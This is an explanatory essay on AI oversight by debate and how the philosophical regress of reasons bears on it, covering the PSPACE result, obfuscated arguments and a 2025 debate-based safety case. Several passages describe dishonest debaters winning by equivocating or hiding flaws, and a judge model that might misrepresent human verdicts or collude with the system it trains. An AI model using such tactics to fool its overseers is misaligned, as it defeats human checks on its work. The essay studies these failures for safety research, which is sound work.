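# What AI oversight by debate assumes about the structure of justification

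## AI debate and the regress of reasons

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Two AI systems debate a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. The verdict determines the reward from which the two systems learn. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, set out the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and researchers have since tried it with both people and language models as judges.

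Debate relies on the argument narrowing with each exchange until it reaches a checkable claim, one the judge can settle without further argument, so the judge need not understand the whole question. The question of whether arguments must narrow in this way is much older than computing. Anyone who gives a reason can be asked for a further reason behind it, and philosophers have never agreed on where this series ends, or whether it must end.

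### How the debate game works

Scalable oversight is the general problem of supervising AI systems more intelligent than people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) points out that current methods of aligning AI systems with human aims depend on human feedback. This feedback is of little use when the person giving it cannot tell good work from bad, and errors and harmful behaviour may then go unnoticed.

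Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much help a human supervisor can give. In the simplest tasks, a person can show the system what to do, such as by labelling an image or guiding a robotic gripper to a block. Other tasks are too hard for a person to perform, but the person can easily recognise when they are done well, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot. In still harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for the person to spot. A second AI system could point them out, but its criticisms may also be hard to judge and may have flaws that need pointing out in turn. In debate, the natural limit of this series, two systems keep pointing out flaws in each other's arguments until the human judge has enough information to decide.

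In its basic form the game has five rules:

1. Both debaters see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater won.
5. The game is zero-sum: whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

The judge follows instructions in ordinary language, for example to favour whichever debater said the most useful true thing. Each debater chooses the answer it expects to be able to defend, so none is assigned to the false side. Because the reward is zero-sum, each gains by exposing weaknesses in the other's case. The debaters learn by playing against copies of themselves, as game-playing programs do. Once they are trained, a user can ask for an answer and skip the debate. The scheme depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim,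 that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They leave it to experiment to determine whether the claim holds in any given setting.

AI researchers also use "debate" for methods in which several models discuss a problem in rounds and then take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes these methods from debate before a judge, which is the only kind this section discusses.

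Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, answers "Alaska". A judge who hears only this cannot tell whether a better destination exists. Bob, the second debater, answers "Bali", which is warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that Bali is impossible because the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. After four statements, the debate has narrowed from a broad question about the best holiday to a question about how long it takes to get a passport.

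It matters just as much that nobody compares beaches, lists summer temperatures or brings up other places. The full reason for the right answer is a tree containing every point, every reply and every reply to a reply, which is far too large to show to anyone. The debate follows one path through this tree. If both players are strong, each will have steered towards the weakest point in the other's case, so the outcome of that path is evidence about the whole tree. This only works if debaters have to keep to their line of argument. If Alice had answered the Bali proposal by switching to Hawaii, she should have lost, because she would have conceded that Bali beats Alaska. Irving and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, debate could let a fast but limited judge decide every problem in the class PSPACE, which includes problems far beyond what such a judge could check alone.

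A judge's feeling of certainty is a poor guide to when the debate should stop. After Bob's first answer, the judge may think Bali is obviously right, having forgotten about the passport. After Alice's reply, the judge may think Alaska is obviously right, never having heard of expedited service. Irving and colleagues therefore let the debate end when one debater resigns because it no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the plain-language announcement of the paper, describes the dispute as narrowing to "a claim that is simple enough for direct judging". The holiday debate meets both conditions at the same point, but in other debates a debater may resign merely because it has run out of persuasive things to say, even though the judge still can't check the disputed point.

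Irving and colleagues' comparison of debate to the board game Go obscures this difficulty. A novice cannot evaluate a single move by a champion program, but can let two copies of the program play the game out and count the score. This works because the rules of Go guarantee a final position that anyone can score. A debate also ends, because the number of statements is limited, but its rules do not guarantee that the judge can check the last statement.

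The method is still in dispute. At a conference in August 2026, Irving argued over scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records the exchange. Yudkowsky opened by saying that present human institutions cannot align superhuman systems, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

### The regress of reasons

The holiday debate ended at a fact about passports, but Alice could have gone on to ask how Bob knows that the expedited service takes two weeks. If Bob cited the passport office, she could have asked why anyone should trust it. The regress of reasons is the series that arises when each reason needs a reason of its own.

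Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *The Regress Problem*, give a fuller example. A man believes that a poisonous snake is under his bed, because a neighbour has told him that one escaped from the zoo. The neighbour has it from a text message sent by the police. The head of police has it from the director of the zoo, who has it from the curator of the reptile house. Writing *q* for the belief about the snake and A₁, A₂ and so on for the successive reasons, they draw the chain as

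q ← A₁ ← A₂ ← A₃ ← A₄ …

where each arrow runs from a reason to the thing it supports. They grant that anyone who really made all these telephone calls would seem a little unwell. Their concern is with the principle that a reason is good only if another good reason stands behind it. If that is right, it is hard to see how the man could be entitled to stop anywhere.

The classic statement of the regress problem comes from *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* by Sextus Empiricus, a physician and philosopher probably of the second century AD. Sextus recorded five "modes", or patterns of argument, that sceptics used to leave a dispute unresolved. A later ancient source credits them to Agrippa, a philosopher about whom almost nothing else is known. Two of the modes raise a question by pointing out that people disagree about it or that things appear differently to different observers. The other three challenge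 any answer. If the speaker supports each proof with a further proof, the series is infinite and the argument has no starting point. If the speaker assumes something without proof, an opponent may equally well assume the opposite. If the proof relies on the claim it is meant to support, the argument is circular and establishes neither the proof nor the claim.

Sextus shows how the modes work together. Suppose a dispute is about something perceived by the senses. Settling it by another perception raises the same question about that perception, and so on without end. Settling it by reasoning doesn't help, because people also dispute the conclusions of reasoning, and anyone who uses the senses to confirm those conclusions is arguing in a circle. Sextus concludes that one should suspend judgement. The sceptics welcomed this result because they thought it brought peace of mind, but the basic debate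 game doesn't allow it, since the judge has to name a winner.

*Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) states as a theorem about graphs that a chain of reasons stops, circles or never ends. If every claim is a point, with an arrow from each reason to what it supports, then a walk backwards along the arrows from any point either reaches a point with no arrow leading into it, returns to a point already visited, or passes through new points for ever. This holds whatever justification is. The theorem allows one structure to contain several of these patterns, so part of a debater's case might rest on a checkable claim while another part is circular. An argument is well-founded if every path of reasons in it ends after finitely many steps and none returns to an earlier claim. A well-founded argument can still be bad, since a path can end in a wild guess as easily as in an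 observation.

Three theories of justification correspond to the three possibilities.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* divides foundationalism into two theses: some beliefs are justified without depending on any others, and every other justified belief ultimately depends on these. Someone may infer that there is a dog in the neighbourhood from the fact that the people next door have one, but the belief that one has a headache does not seem to rest on any inference. For a foundationalist, the snake chain might end with the curator looking into an empty cage. The curator's belief would not be an arbitrary stopping point, because something other than a further belief would justify it. Foundationalists disagree about what justifies such beliefs and how secure they are. Descartes looked for beliefs that could not be mistaken, while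 many later foundationalists accept starting points that new evidence could overturn.

Coherentism is the view that beliefs are justified by belonging to a mutually supporting system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains that most coherentists reject the idea that justification passes along a line from one belief to the next. They think justification belongs primarily to the system as a whole, and a single belief is justified by its place in that system. This view is easily mistaken for a defence of arguing in circles, with A supporting B, B supporting C and C supporting A. In a robbery case, for example, the claims might be that John was at the scene, that he owns a gun of the type the robber used, and that he paid a large sum into the bank the next day. None follows logically from the other two, but each is more likely if the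 others are true. Coherentists think of a person's beliefs as a very large web of such connections. They need not accept the separate theory that coherence makes a belief true.

Infinitism is the view that justification requires an unending series of non-repeating reasons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* derives it from two conditions: a belief cannot appear among its own reasons, and no reason is good enough without a further reason. Infinitists do not require anyone to recite the whole series. They accept that every chain of reasons people give comes to an end, but hold that the last reason given can still be legitimately challenged. Klein, the view's best-known defender, adds in *Infinitism* that giving reasons strengthens a belief even though no reason is final. The further reasons do not have to be in someone's mind already. In Klein's example,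 a person who has never thought about the sum of 366 and 71 can still work it out on request, and that is enough for the answer to be available as a reason.

### Being justified and justifying to someone

People often use "justification" without distinguishing whether a belief is justified from whether the person who holds it can justify it to a challenger. Alston (1985), in *Concepts of Epistemic Justification*, calls the first a state and the second an activity. Someone who sees milk on the table is justified in believing it is there without having done anything to show that it is. Most of what people know through their senses is justified in this way. A small child, or an adult who argues poorly, can be fully justified in a belief but unable to defend it.

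The two questions can also have different answers about structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of foundationalism can reply that a circular inference might justify a belief while remaining "dialectically ineffective", that is, useless for persuading someone who doubts it. A coherentist can therefore consistently tell a debate judge to reject a circular argument. In *Epistemic and dialectical regress*, Rescorla (2009) accepts foundations for justified belief but not for conversation, where every assertion needs a defence once someone challenges it. Rescorla does not find the resulting regress worrying, but a debate judge might, because on this view an opponent could properly ask for another reason even when a debater's belief rests on a firm foundation.

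Much depends on what counts as a challenge. Philosophers on the other side of this dispute, whom Rescorla calls dialectical foundationalists, hold that some assertions need no defence against a bare request for justification, such as "How do you know?" That question adds no new information and can follow any statement, whereas every challenge in the holiday example gave new information, namely that the passport would be late and that the expedited service was quick.

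A debate directly tests only the activity of justifying an answer: whether one debater answered the other to a particular judge's satisfaction within a set number of statements. An AI system might have excellent grounds for a forecast, spread across millions of records, and lose because it could not lay them out for the judge. Another might win with a belief it had no good grounds for because its opponent failed to find the weak point. Concluding that the winner's answer is right therefore requires a further premise, that true answers are easier to defend than false ones, which is a version of the central claim of Irving and colleagues.

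That premise is most plausible when the reasons end in something the judge can check. A debater may instead present an ungrounded web, a set of claims that support one another but have no support from outside the set, so that each challenge leads to another claim in the set. Or the debater may present an endless chain, an argument that can always be continued without reaching a checkable claim. A dishonest debater could use either one as a tactic, and an honest debater may have nothing better to offer if the reasons on some subject really do have that structure.

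## What the debate proposals say about where arguments end

The texts of the researchers who developed debate commit them to a view about where reasons end, although they were designing a training method and did not need to defend a theory of justification. In the holiday example, the judge hears a single path through the tree of arguments, and the debate stops when one debater resigns. Irving and colleagues add two conditions that the example leaves out.

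One requirement of debate is that the judge's opinion settles. A debate has to be reasonably short, so by the last statement further argument should no longer change the judge's mind. If each new statement still swings the judge to the other side, the method has failed. Researchers can measure this by asking for the judge's opinion at several points during the debate.

The other condition for debate to work is that the debaters cannot fake the evidence they reveal. Some questions involve material too large for a judge to examine, such as an enormous photograph of the sky, so the debaters may reveal small pieces of it. Irving and colleagues illustrated this with a game in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge does not. Each debater can talk freely but may reveal only one pixel. Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye, and Bob says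 it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about a particular pixel, which Alice reveals. The pixel can end the dispute because it comes from the photograph and not from either debater.

A set of claims that support only one another could meet the condition about opinion, since a judge may stop wavering just because the claims fit together. Only the condition about evidence connects the debate to something outside it.

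### The PSPACE theorem

The mathematical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, which reads a question q and the debaters' statements and returns a verdict of true or false. H must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. The debaters have unlimited computing power. The power of the method then grows with the number of moves:

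- With no debaters, the judge computes H(q) alone. This covers the class P, the problems that an algorithm can solve quickly.
- With one debater making one statement x, the answer is yes if ∃x H(q, x), that is, if some statement passes the judge's check. This covers NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check once someone has found them.
- If Bob may reply to Alice with a statement y, Alice wins only if ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Alice needs a statement that survives every possible reply.
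- If the number of moves can grow with the length of the question, the condition becomes ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …). This covers PSPACE, the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

The theorem is that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play, over polynomially many moves, gives the right answer. The proof is short because it uses the textbook result that every PSPACE problem has an equivalent formula that alternates between "there exists" and "for all". Each "there exists" is a move for Alice, and each "for all" is a move for Bob. If the true answer is yes, Alice always has a winning move, and if it is no, Bob does.

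So a weak judge can settle a question even when the full tree of arguments about it is far too large for anyone to read. The theorem assumes that arguments end in something the judge can settle, because the set-up limits the number of moves and has H return a verdict on every completed exchange. It therefore gives no evidence that reasons about, say, a moral question take this form. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results only as analogies.

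The debate proposals also include a way to shorten long arguments. Alice states what the first half of the argument establishes, and Bob chooses which half to dispute. Ten such choices reduce a chain of 1,000 steps to a single step. But the method only works if the chain has two ends. An endless chain has no halfway point, because wherever a debater cuts it, at least one part is still endless.

### Counting primes down to one number

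Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number. A judge can quickly test whether one number is prime but cannot test every number in the range. In the debate that Irving and colleagues describe, Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half-counts must be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat this until the range is a single number, which the judge can test.

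*Writeup*, an early 2020 report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on OpenAI's trials of debate between people, gives a small example. The dishonest debater claims there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19). The report's example stops at the range from 6 to 10, and the table continues it to a single number.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits the range |
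|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 9 | 8 | 5 up to 10, and 4 from 11 to 20 |
| 1 to 10 | 5 | 4 | 3 up to 5, and 2 from 6 to 10 |
| 6 to 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 from 6 to 7, and 1 from 8 to 10 |
| 8 to 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 at 8, and 1 from 9 to 10 |
| 9 to 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 at 9, and 0 at 10 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | No further split: the judge tests 9 |

The judge only adds two small numbers at each split and tests whether 9 is prime at the end, so the judge never has to count primes. Alice loses because 9 is 3 × 3. If Alice had answered eight and kept to the true counts, Bob would have had no false claim to pursue. Each split halves the range, so a range of a million numbers takes only about 20 splits.

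The judge has also accepted several claims without testing them, such as the claim that there are four primes from 11 to 20. The judge's only reason to accept it is that Bob, who wanted to win, didn't challenge it. Barnes and colleagues make it an explicit rule that judges should assume at least one debater is perfectly honest, and so may take whatever both debaters agree on as true. A debate therefore rests on one claim that the judge checks and many others that an opponent has conceded.

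This is a partial answer to Sextus, who objected that if one speaker assumes something without proof, an opponent may assume the opposite with equal right. In debate the opponent has a strong incentive to do so, so a failure to challenge the assumption is evidence that it is sound. This evidence is weak if both debaters share the same error. *How to Avoid Debate*, a 2026 paper on checking the work of a single AI system, similarly objects that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic.

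### Weak factored cognition

In the prime example, it is obvious that a suitable tree exists. For most questions, this is an assumption. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, stated it precisely in a comment on Abram Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. Factored cognition is the idea that people can solve a hard problem by dividing it into small questions that are answerable separately. In Shah's strong version, a person can either answer a question directly or find the right way to divide it. In the weak version, the right division only has to exist. Every question with a correct answer has a decomposition tree that meets three conditions:

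1. At every leaf, a human can verify that the answer is correct.
2. At every other point, a human can verify that the answer is correct, assuming that the answers directly below it are correct.
3. A human never verifies an incorrect answer when the answers below it are correct.

According to Shah, debate relies on the weak version and on debaters being able to find the whole tree. An honest debater can then answer the question at a leaf directly and let the judge verify the answer. Anywhere else, the debater states the answers to the sub-questions and claims that the overall answer follows from them. If an opponent disputes a sub-answer, the debate moves one level closer to a leaf.

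The three conditions do not make the tree finite, and in an infinite tree this strategy might never reach a leaf. Shah acknowledged this later in the discussion and said the definition should probably require a finite tree. Even a finite tree may be too deep for a debate with a fixed number of rounds. Such a debate would need every question to have a tree no deeper than the number of rounds, and Shah thought that presumably not every question does.

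Demski objected that some true answers have no tree. Suppose Plato ate fish for lunch two days before meeting Socrates, and no evidence of the meal survives. "Fish" is then the true answer, but nobody could argue for it. Shah replied that the "correct" answer is the one people would want from an AI system if they knew everything the system knows. Here that would be "nobody can tell", or a guess based on what ancient Greeks usually ate. This reply saves the assumption by narrowing it from all truths to what an AI system can reasonably believe. Shah also set aside an important group of cases, in which a system knows something but cannot justify it to people.

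Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, define the assumption formally. Their decomposition tree has depth d and width q. The original question is at level d, and every question above level 0 splits into q sub-questions on the next level down. A rule fixed at the start turns correct answers to the sub-questions into the correct answer to the question above. The rule might require every sub-claim to be true, or only a majority. The questions at level 0 are the leaves, and a single query to human judgement gives the correct answer to each. With five sub-questions at every split and a depth of six, the tree has 15,625 leaves, and a single debate reaches one of them.

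Numbering the levels rules out endless chains, since each step down lowers the level by one. It also makes circular arguments useless, because even if the same question comes up again lower in the tree, the path still has to end at a leaf that a human judges.

The definition by Li and colleagues also removes the possibility of a mistaken judge, because it takes the correct answer at a leaf to be whatever human judgement returns. In Shah's version, a person verifies that a leaf's answer is correct, so the person's verdict can differ from the truth. Li and colleagues' definition is convenient for proving theorems, but any gap between human judgement and the truth then has to be treated separately.

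### Four assumptions

These texts rely on four assumptions that are easy to run together, because in the prime example they all hold:

- Paths end. Every line of argument finishes within the number of steps the debate allows.
- Leaves are checkable. The judge can settle the claim at the end of each path.
- Steps are locally checkable. The judge can tell whether a claim follows from the claims directly below it without examining the rest of the tree.
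- Flaws can be found. If an argument is wrong, the opposing debater can locate a false claim and steer the debate towards it.

Each of the four can fail while the others hold.

Go shows how a path can be too long. Professional games rarely last more than 400 moves, but Irving and colleagues cite artificial games of more than 10⁴⁷ moves. Anyone who knows the rules can check each move and count the final score, but no debate could reach the end of such a game.

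Other arguments never end. Suppose Alice claims that a computer program will run for ever because it does not stop at its first step and will run for ever from there. She can make the same argument about the second step, then the third, and so on. Each inference is valid, and the judge can check each step the program takes. If the program did stop, a capable Bob could name the step where it stopped. But if Alice is right, the argument never reaches a last claim.

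Irving and colleagues also give a case in which the only problem is the leaf. The debaters argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails, and nobody ever shows the judge the coin. The argument is one step long and both debaters know which of them is lying, but the debate is useless because the judge can't check the answer.

Much of the theory assumes that steps can be checked locally. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, for example, models an AI system's work as a computation in which people can judge each step. Irving and colleagues test the idea on a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, which the debaters narrow down to one inference: the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique, and left adjoints are unique, so the free functor is unique. A judge who has never heard of functors can still see that the conclusion follows. Irving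 and colleagues expect this to make readers uneasy, and they wonder whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but is not.

An argument can be flawed even though each step looks sound on its own, if a word changes its meaning between steps. Barnes and colleagues found an example in a physics debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this does not show that the water will spill. If it means the ice and the air together, its displacement does not increase. The dishonest debater could choose whichever meaning suited the step under challenge, and a judge who looked at either step alone would find nothing wrong. The honest debater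 could see the flaw but had trouble explaining it within the character limit.

The halving method also works for checking a long simulation if each step can have only one outcome. But it can fail if the steps involve chance. Irving and colleagues note that a dishonest debater can then choose outcomes that are each plausible but together extremely unlikely. If 100 coin tosses all land heads, for instance, no single toss is suspicious, but nobody should accept the run as typical.

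The last assumption fails when debaters have limited computing power. In the PSPACE theorem, Bob can compute anything, so he always knows which half-count is false. Li and colleagues point out that finding a false sub-claim may take far more computation than making one up. If Bob knew only that the total number of primes was wrong, he would have to guess which half-count was false at each split. If exactly one were false each time, his chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (December 2020), call an argument obfuscated when it has a fatal flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate.

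An endless chain of justification violates the assumption that paths end, and so does an ungrounded web, because a path through it keeps returning to claims the debater has already made. Limiting the number of statements forces the path to stop, but it stops at a claim the judge can't check.

### Leaves that can be wrong

The first two assumptions make debate a form of foundationalism, though a more modest one than Descartes's. A leaf in a debate only has to be a claim that the judge can decide without more help from the debaters, and the judge may use inference and background knowledge to decide it. Seeing that 9 is not prime takes a small calculation, so a philosopher might well say that the belief rests on other beliefs. A coherentist could even say that the judge accepts a leaf because it fits with everything else the judge believes. The debate has to end even if the judge's own reasons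 have no end point. Where it ends depends on the judge, since a physicist can settle a claim about buoyancy that a layperson would need someone to explain.

The tree also need not match how an AI system reached its answer. Barnes and Christiano note that an honest debater may have relied on intuitions and shortcuts, and may then have to build a quite different argument for the judge. Weak factored cognition is a claim about what a debater can defend to a person, so it could be true of a system whose own beliefs have no foundations.

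Some researchers want more than this. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic hopes that each answer people rely on will trace back to a situation where a human fully understood why it was correct. The prime debate falls well short of that, because a judge who finds that 9 is not prime learns that Alice's total was wrong but not why the right total is eight.

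Judges will also get some leaves wrong. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, assumes that human judges are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. In its proposed safeguard, Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it, and Bob may change the human answers to any set of questions no larger than that fraction. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that still holds with that many errors, wherever they occur. The leaves can then be fallible, as long as the conclusion does not depend on just a few of them.

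It is difficult to decide which questions the fraction refers to. People might be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, but skilled debaters could steer every debate towards the other 1%. A judge's good record on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence that they will be right about the unusual questions at the ends of debates.

### Knowledge that does not narrow to one claim

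Irving and colleagues themselves had doubts about the tree in 2018, because many judgements combine several lines of evidence but a debate follows only one. Under their rules, a debater can win by refuting just one of an opponent's several points. This reduces a large tree to a single path, and it suits arguments in which every step is necessary.

It suits other arguments badly. Suppose ten independent symptoms each double the odds that a patient has a certain disease, so that together they multiply the odds by 1,024. If an opponent shows that one symptom was misread, the other nine still multiply the odds by 512. The diagnosis may still be sound, but a judge who has heard only about the misread symptom might think it has been refuted.

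Irving and colleagues propose two remedies. Debaters could state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if its defender has overstated that confidence. Or one debater could summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. Irving and colleagues say the second remedy works perfectly when the pieces combine by a simple operation such as addition, but might not work in general. In the symptoms example, the diagnosis depends heavily on whether the symptoms are independent. If three of them come from the same faulty test, the mistake is in how the doctor combined the symptoms rather than in any one of them, and the judge might not understand probability well enough to notice.

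Fixing the rule for combining evidence in advance, as Li and colleagues do, would help in some cases. One of their examples is a statistical assumption that counts as justified if most of the correct published papers on the subject support it. A debater can then lose the argument over one paper without losing the case. But the parties have to agree beforehand that a majority is the right test, and in many real disputes they disagree about how to weigh the evidence.

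This problem resembles the coherentist view that support belongs to a system of beliefs as a whole, but it can arise even when the beliefs rest on observation. A nurse could have observed and recorded every symptom. The leaves of the argument would then be sound, and the difficulty would lie in the step from them to the diagnosis.

Experience with human debaters led Barnes and Christiano to a deeper doubt about whether debate can capture much of what experts know. They think people know things in broadly two ways, either by reasoning step by step or by learning from data and generalising. Debate is aimed at the first, but experts often rely on the second. It seems to them that experts are justified in having 90% confidence far more often than they could write down, in a reasonable time, an argument for that confidence that a layperson could check at every step. Experts use concepts that laypeople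 lack, and they often trust them because of long experience, without having an argument from simpler principles.

Barnes described a version of this problem for AI systems in a 2021 interview with Filan, an AI safety podcast host. A model might rely on a rule of thumb that worked on all its training data. To check in a debate that the rule had worked, someone would have to go through all that data again, which nobody could do every time such a question came up.

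Barnes and colleagues had already met a simple human example in a physics question about a slinky, a loose toy spring that behaves in a surprising way. Videos showed beyond doubt what the spring does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation of why. They dropped the question because they did not expect debate to work when a debater can only say that the evidence shows something is true. For a foundationalist, the video would be an excellent place for the argument to stop, and if the judge could watch it, the debate would end in one step. The slinky question is therefore evidence against debate as a way of extracting explanations, but not against the idea that reasons end in observations. Barnes's rule of thumb is harder to deal with, because its support is spread over more observations than any judge could look at.

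Barnes and Christiano report an impression from their trials but give no count of the cases on either side. They also think it's plausible that much of what a model knows can be supported by an argument, perhaps a very long one, that people could follow step by step. But if they are right about experts, weak factored cognition fails for a large class of justified beliefs unless "human-checkable" is broadened to include trusting a well-tested expert.

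### What the 2025 safety case asks of human judges

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what would have to be true for developers to rely on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The sketch covers only questions about AI research that do not involve value judgements.

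A safety case is itself a decomposition tree. The main claim splits into smaller ones, which "must eventually bottom out in evidence". Buhl and colleagues leave some of the evidence boxes in their diagram blank because they do not yet know what could fill them. They say current techniques are not good enough to make the argument strong.

The argument centres on an imaginary procedure, M, which would expand every argument and counterargument and have a judge decide every path. M would take far too much work to run, so debate is supposed to reach nearly the same answers by following one path. The developer therefore has to show both that debate matches M closely enough and that M mostly gives true answers.

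Buhl and colleagues describe two problems that the structure of M could cause. First, some truths may be knowable only through heuristics learned from many examples. They think this is especially plausible in AI research, where a good sense of which projects are promising is hard to defend by argument. Second, the structure of M could allow a false claim to be endorsed. A debater might define a term differently in different sub-claims, as in the iceberg debate, and judges who see only the leaves would miss it. They consider this problem more worrying. Certifying a falsehood could make the system dangerous, whereas failing to reach a truth makes debate less useful.

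The judges must then meet their own two-part standard. First, the systematic error in human judgement must be bounded, meaning there is a limit to how far it departs from the truth in any consistent direction. Random mistakes matter less because they should cancel out over training, but a bias shared by many judges persists, and a debater can learn to exploit it.

The second part arises because people do not have time to judge every debate. An AI model would imitate their judgements, and the amount by which it differs from real human judgement must also be limited. Buhl and colleagues see the main danger as a judge model that deliberately misrepresents what people would say, perhaps in collusion with the system being trained.

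Trial debates could provide evidence for the first part. In mathematics, researchers could compare people's verdicts with known answers, but success there might not carry over to subjects without known answers. In those subjects, researchers could look for familiar biases but might miss unfamiliar ones. Buhl and colleagues also do not know how small the systematic error would have to be.

They expect getting good human judgements to be one of the hardest parts of the case. Better tools for judges might help, as might choosing the right number and type of people. They also suggest letting debaters block kinds of claims that people are likely to get systematically wrong. That would keep bad leaves out of the tree, but any true answer that depended on such claims would need a different argument that ends in something the judge can check.

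## Philosophical arguments for foundations, coherence and endless reasons

The original proposal for AI oversight by debate assumes that a good argument ends in something a judge can check. Aristotle argued for a similar conclusion in the fourth century BC, and foundationalists have used versions of his argument ever since.

### Aristotle's argument for starting points

In *Posterior Analytics*, Aristotle answers two groups of opponents who think that the only way to know something is to demonstrate it, meaning to prove it from premises one already knows. The first group concludes that nobody knows anything, because proofs either go back for ever, so nobody can complete them, or stop at unproved premises, so everything that follows rests on a supposition. The second group holds that people can prove everything, because proofs can run in a circle.

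Aristotle agrees with the first group that nobody can get through an infinite series, but he rejects the assumption both groups share. He argues that since proofs cannot go on for ever or return to where they began, they must start from truths people know without proof.

Aristotle has two main arguments against the circle. The first is that the premises of a proof must be better known than its conclusion. In a circle, each claim would have to be both better known and less well known than the others. The second is a short derivation:

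1. If A, then B.
2. If B, then C.
3. So if A, then C.

A circular argument ends where it started, so C is A. Line 3 then becomes "if A, then A", which holds for every claim, true or false. A longer circle gives the same result. Aristotle calls this "an easy way of proving anything". This is a good objection to a simple circle, but it does not apply to a coherentist who denies that support runs in a line.

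The argument for starting points works by eliminating the alternatives, so it is only as strong as the case against them. Klein points out that it establishes only that if some knowledge comes from reasoning, some does not. A sceptic can accept this and deny that anyone has either kind. According to Klein, the argument presupposes that reasoning alone cannot produce warrant, the quality a belief needs to be knowledge, and that reasoning can pass warrant from one belief to another. Klein rejects the first presupposition and thinks the second is misleading at best.

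Aristotle traces the starting points to perception. All animals perceive, and in some of them the perception persists as memory. Many memories of the same thing make up experience, and experience gives rise to the craftsman's skill and the scientist's knowledge. This explains how people acquire starting points, but a sceptic could still ask why anyone should trust the process.

Aristotle's argument, applied to debate, requires the last claim to be better known than the claim in dispute. The prime-counting debate meets this requirement, because a judge is surer that 9 is 3 × 3 than of how many primes there are up to 20. Aristotle distinguishes what is better known to us from what is better known without qualification, and says strict proof must start from the second. But a debate can only use what is better known to its judge.

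### Foundations that can be wrong

Descartes wanted infallible starting points, which can be defined as beliefs that nobody could hold unless they were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two problems with this definition. First, a mathematical truth cannot be false, so a belief in a difficult theorem would count as a foundation even if it were a lucky guess. Second, few other beliefs qualify. "I exist" and "I have at least one belief" do, but nobody could rebuild ordinary knowledge from these.

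Most foundationalists now accept that foundational beliefs can be wrong. Someone could be justified in believing that they feel a mild pain when the sensation is really an itch. Alston explains in *Two Types of Foundationalism* (1976) that saying a foundation needs no support means only that its justification does not come from other justified beliefs.

Foundationalists then have to explain what justifies such a belief. Michael Huemer holds that if something seems true to a person, that person has some justification for believing it, unless there is reason for doubt. Seeming is different from believing, since two equal lines can still look unequal to someone who has measured them. The main objection is that this view makes justification too easy to get. Suppose Jill is afraid that Jack is angry with her, and her fear makes his face look angry. Many philosophers doubt that the look of his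 face gives her a reason to think he is angry. A judge could be in Jill's position after a debater has spent several statements making a claim seem obvious.

Alvin Goldman's reliabilism instead holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, such as good eyesight in daylight, whether or not the person knows the process is reliable. Hasan, in *The Structure of Justification*, sets out the usual objection, which involves a person whose experiences are exactly like a normal person's but have all been faked by an evil demon. Intuitively, the victim's beliefs are just as justified as a normal person's, but the process behind them almost never produces a true belief about the outside world. Many reliabilists accept that the victim's beliefs are unjustified and say that the intuition is confused.

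A starting point also needs a good inference from it to the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses someone who predicts Fred's early death from a short line on Fred's palm. The person can see the line, but has no reason to think that palm lines have anything to do with length of life. Some foundationalists conclude that inferring P from E takes both justification for E and justification for believing that E makes P probable. The second condition threatens a new regress, because the belief about probability may itself need an inference, which would need another belief about probability. Hasan describes two ways to avoid this regress. People may be able to grasp some connections between evidence and conclusion directly, or it may be enough to make the inference competently, without any further belief about it.

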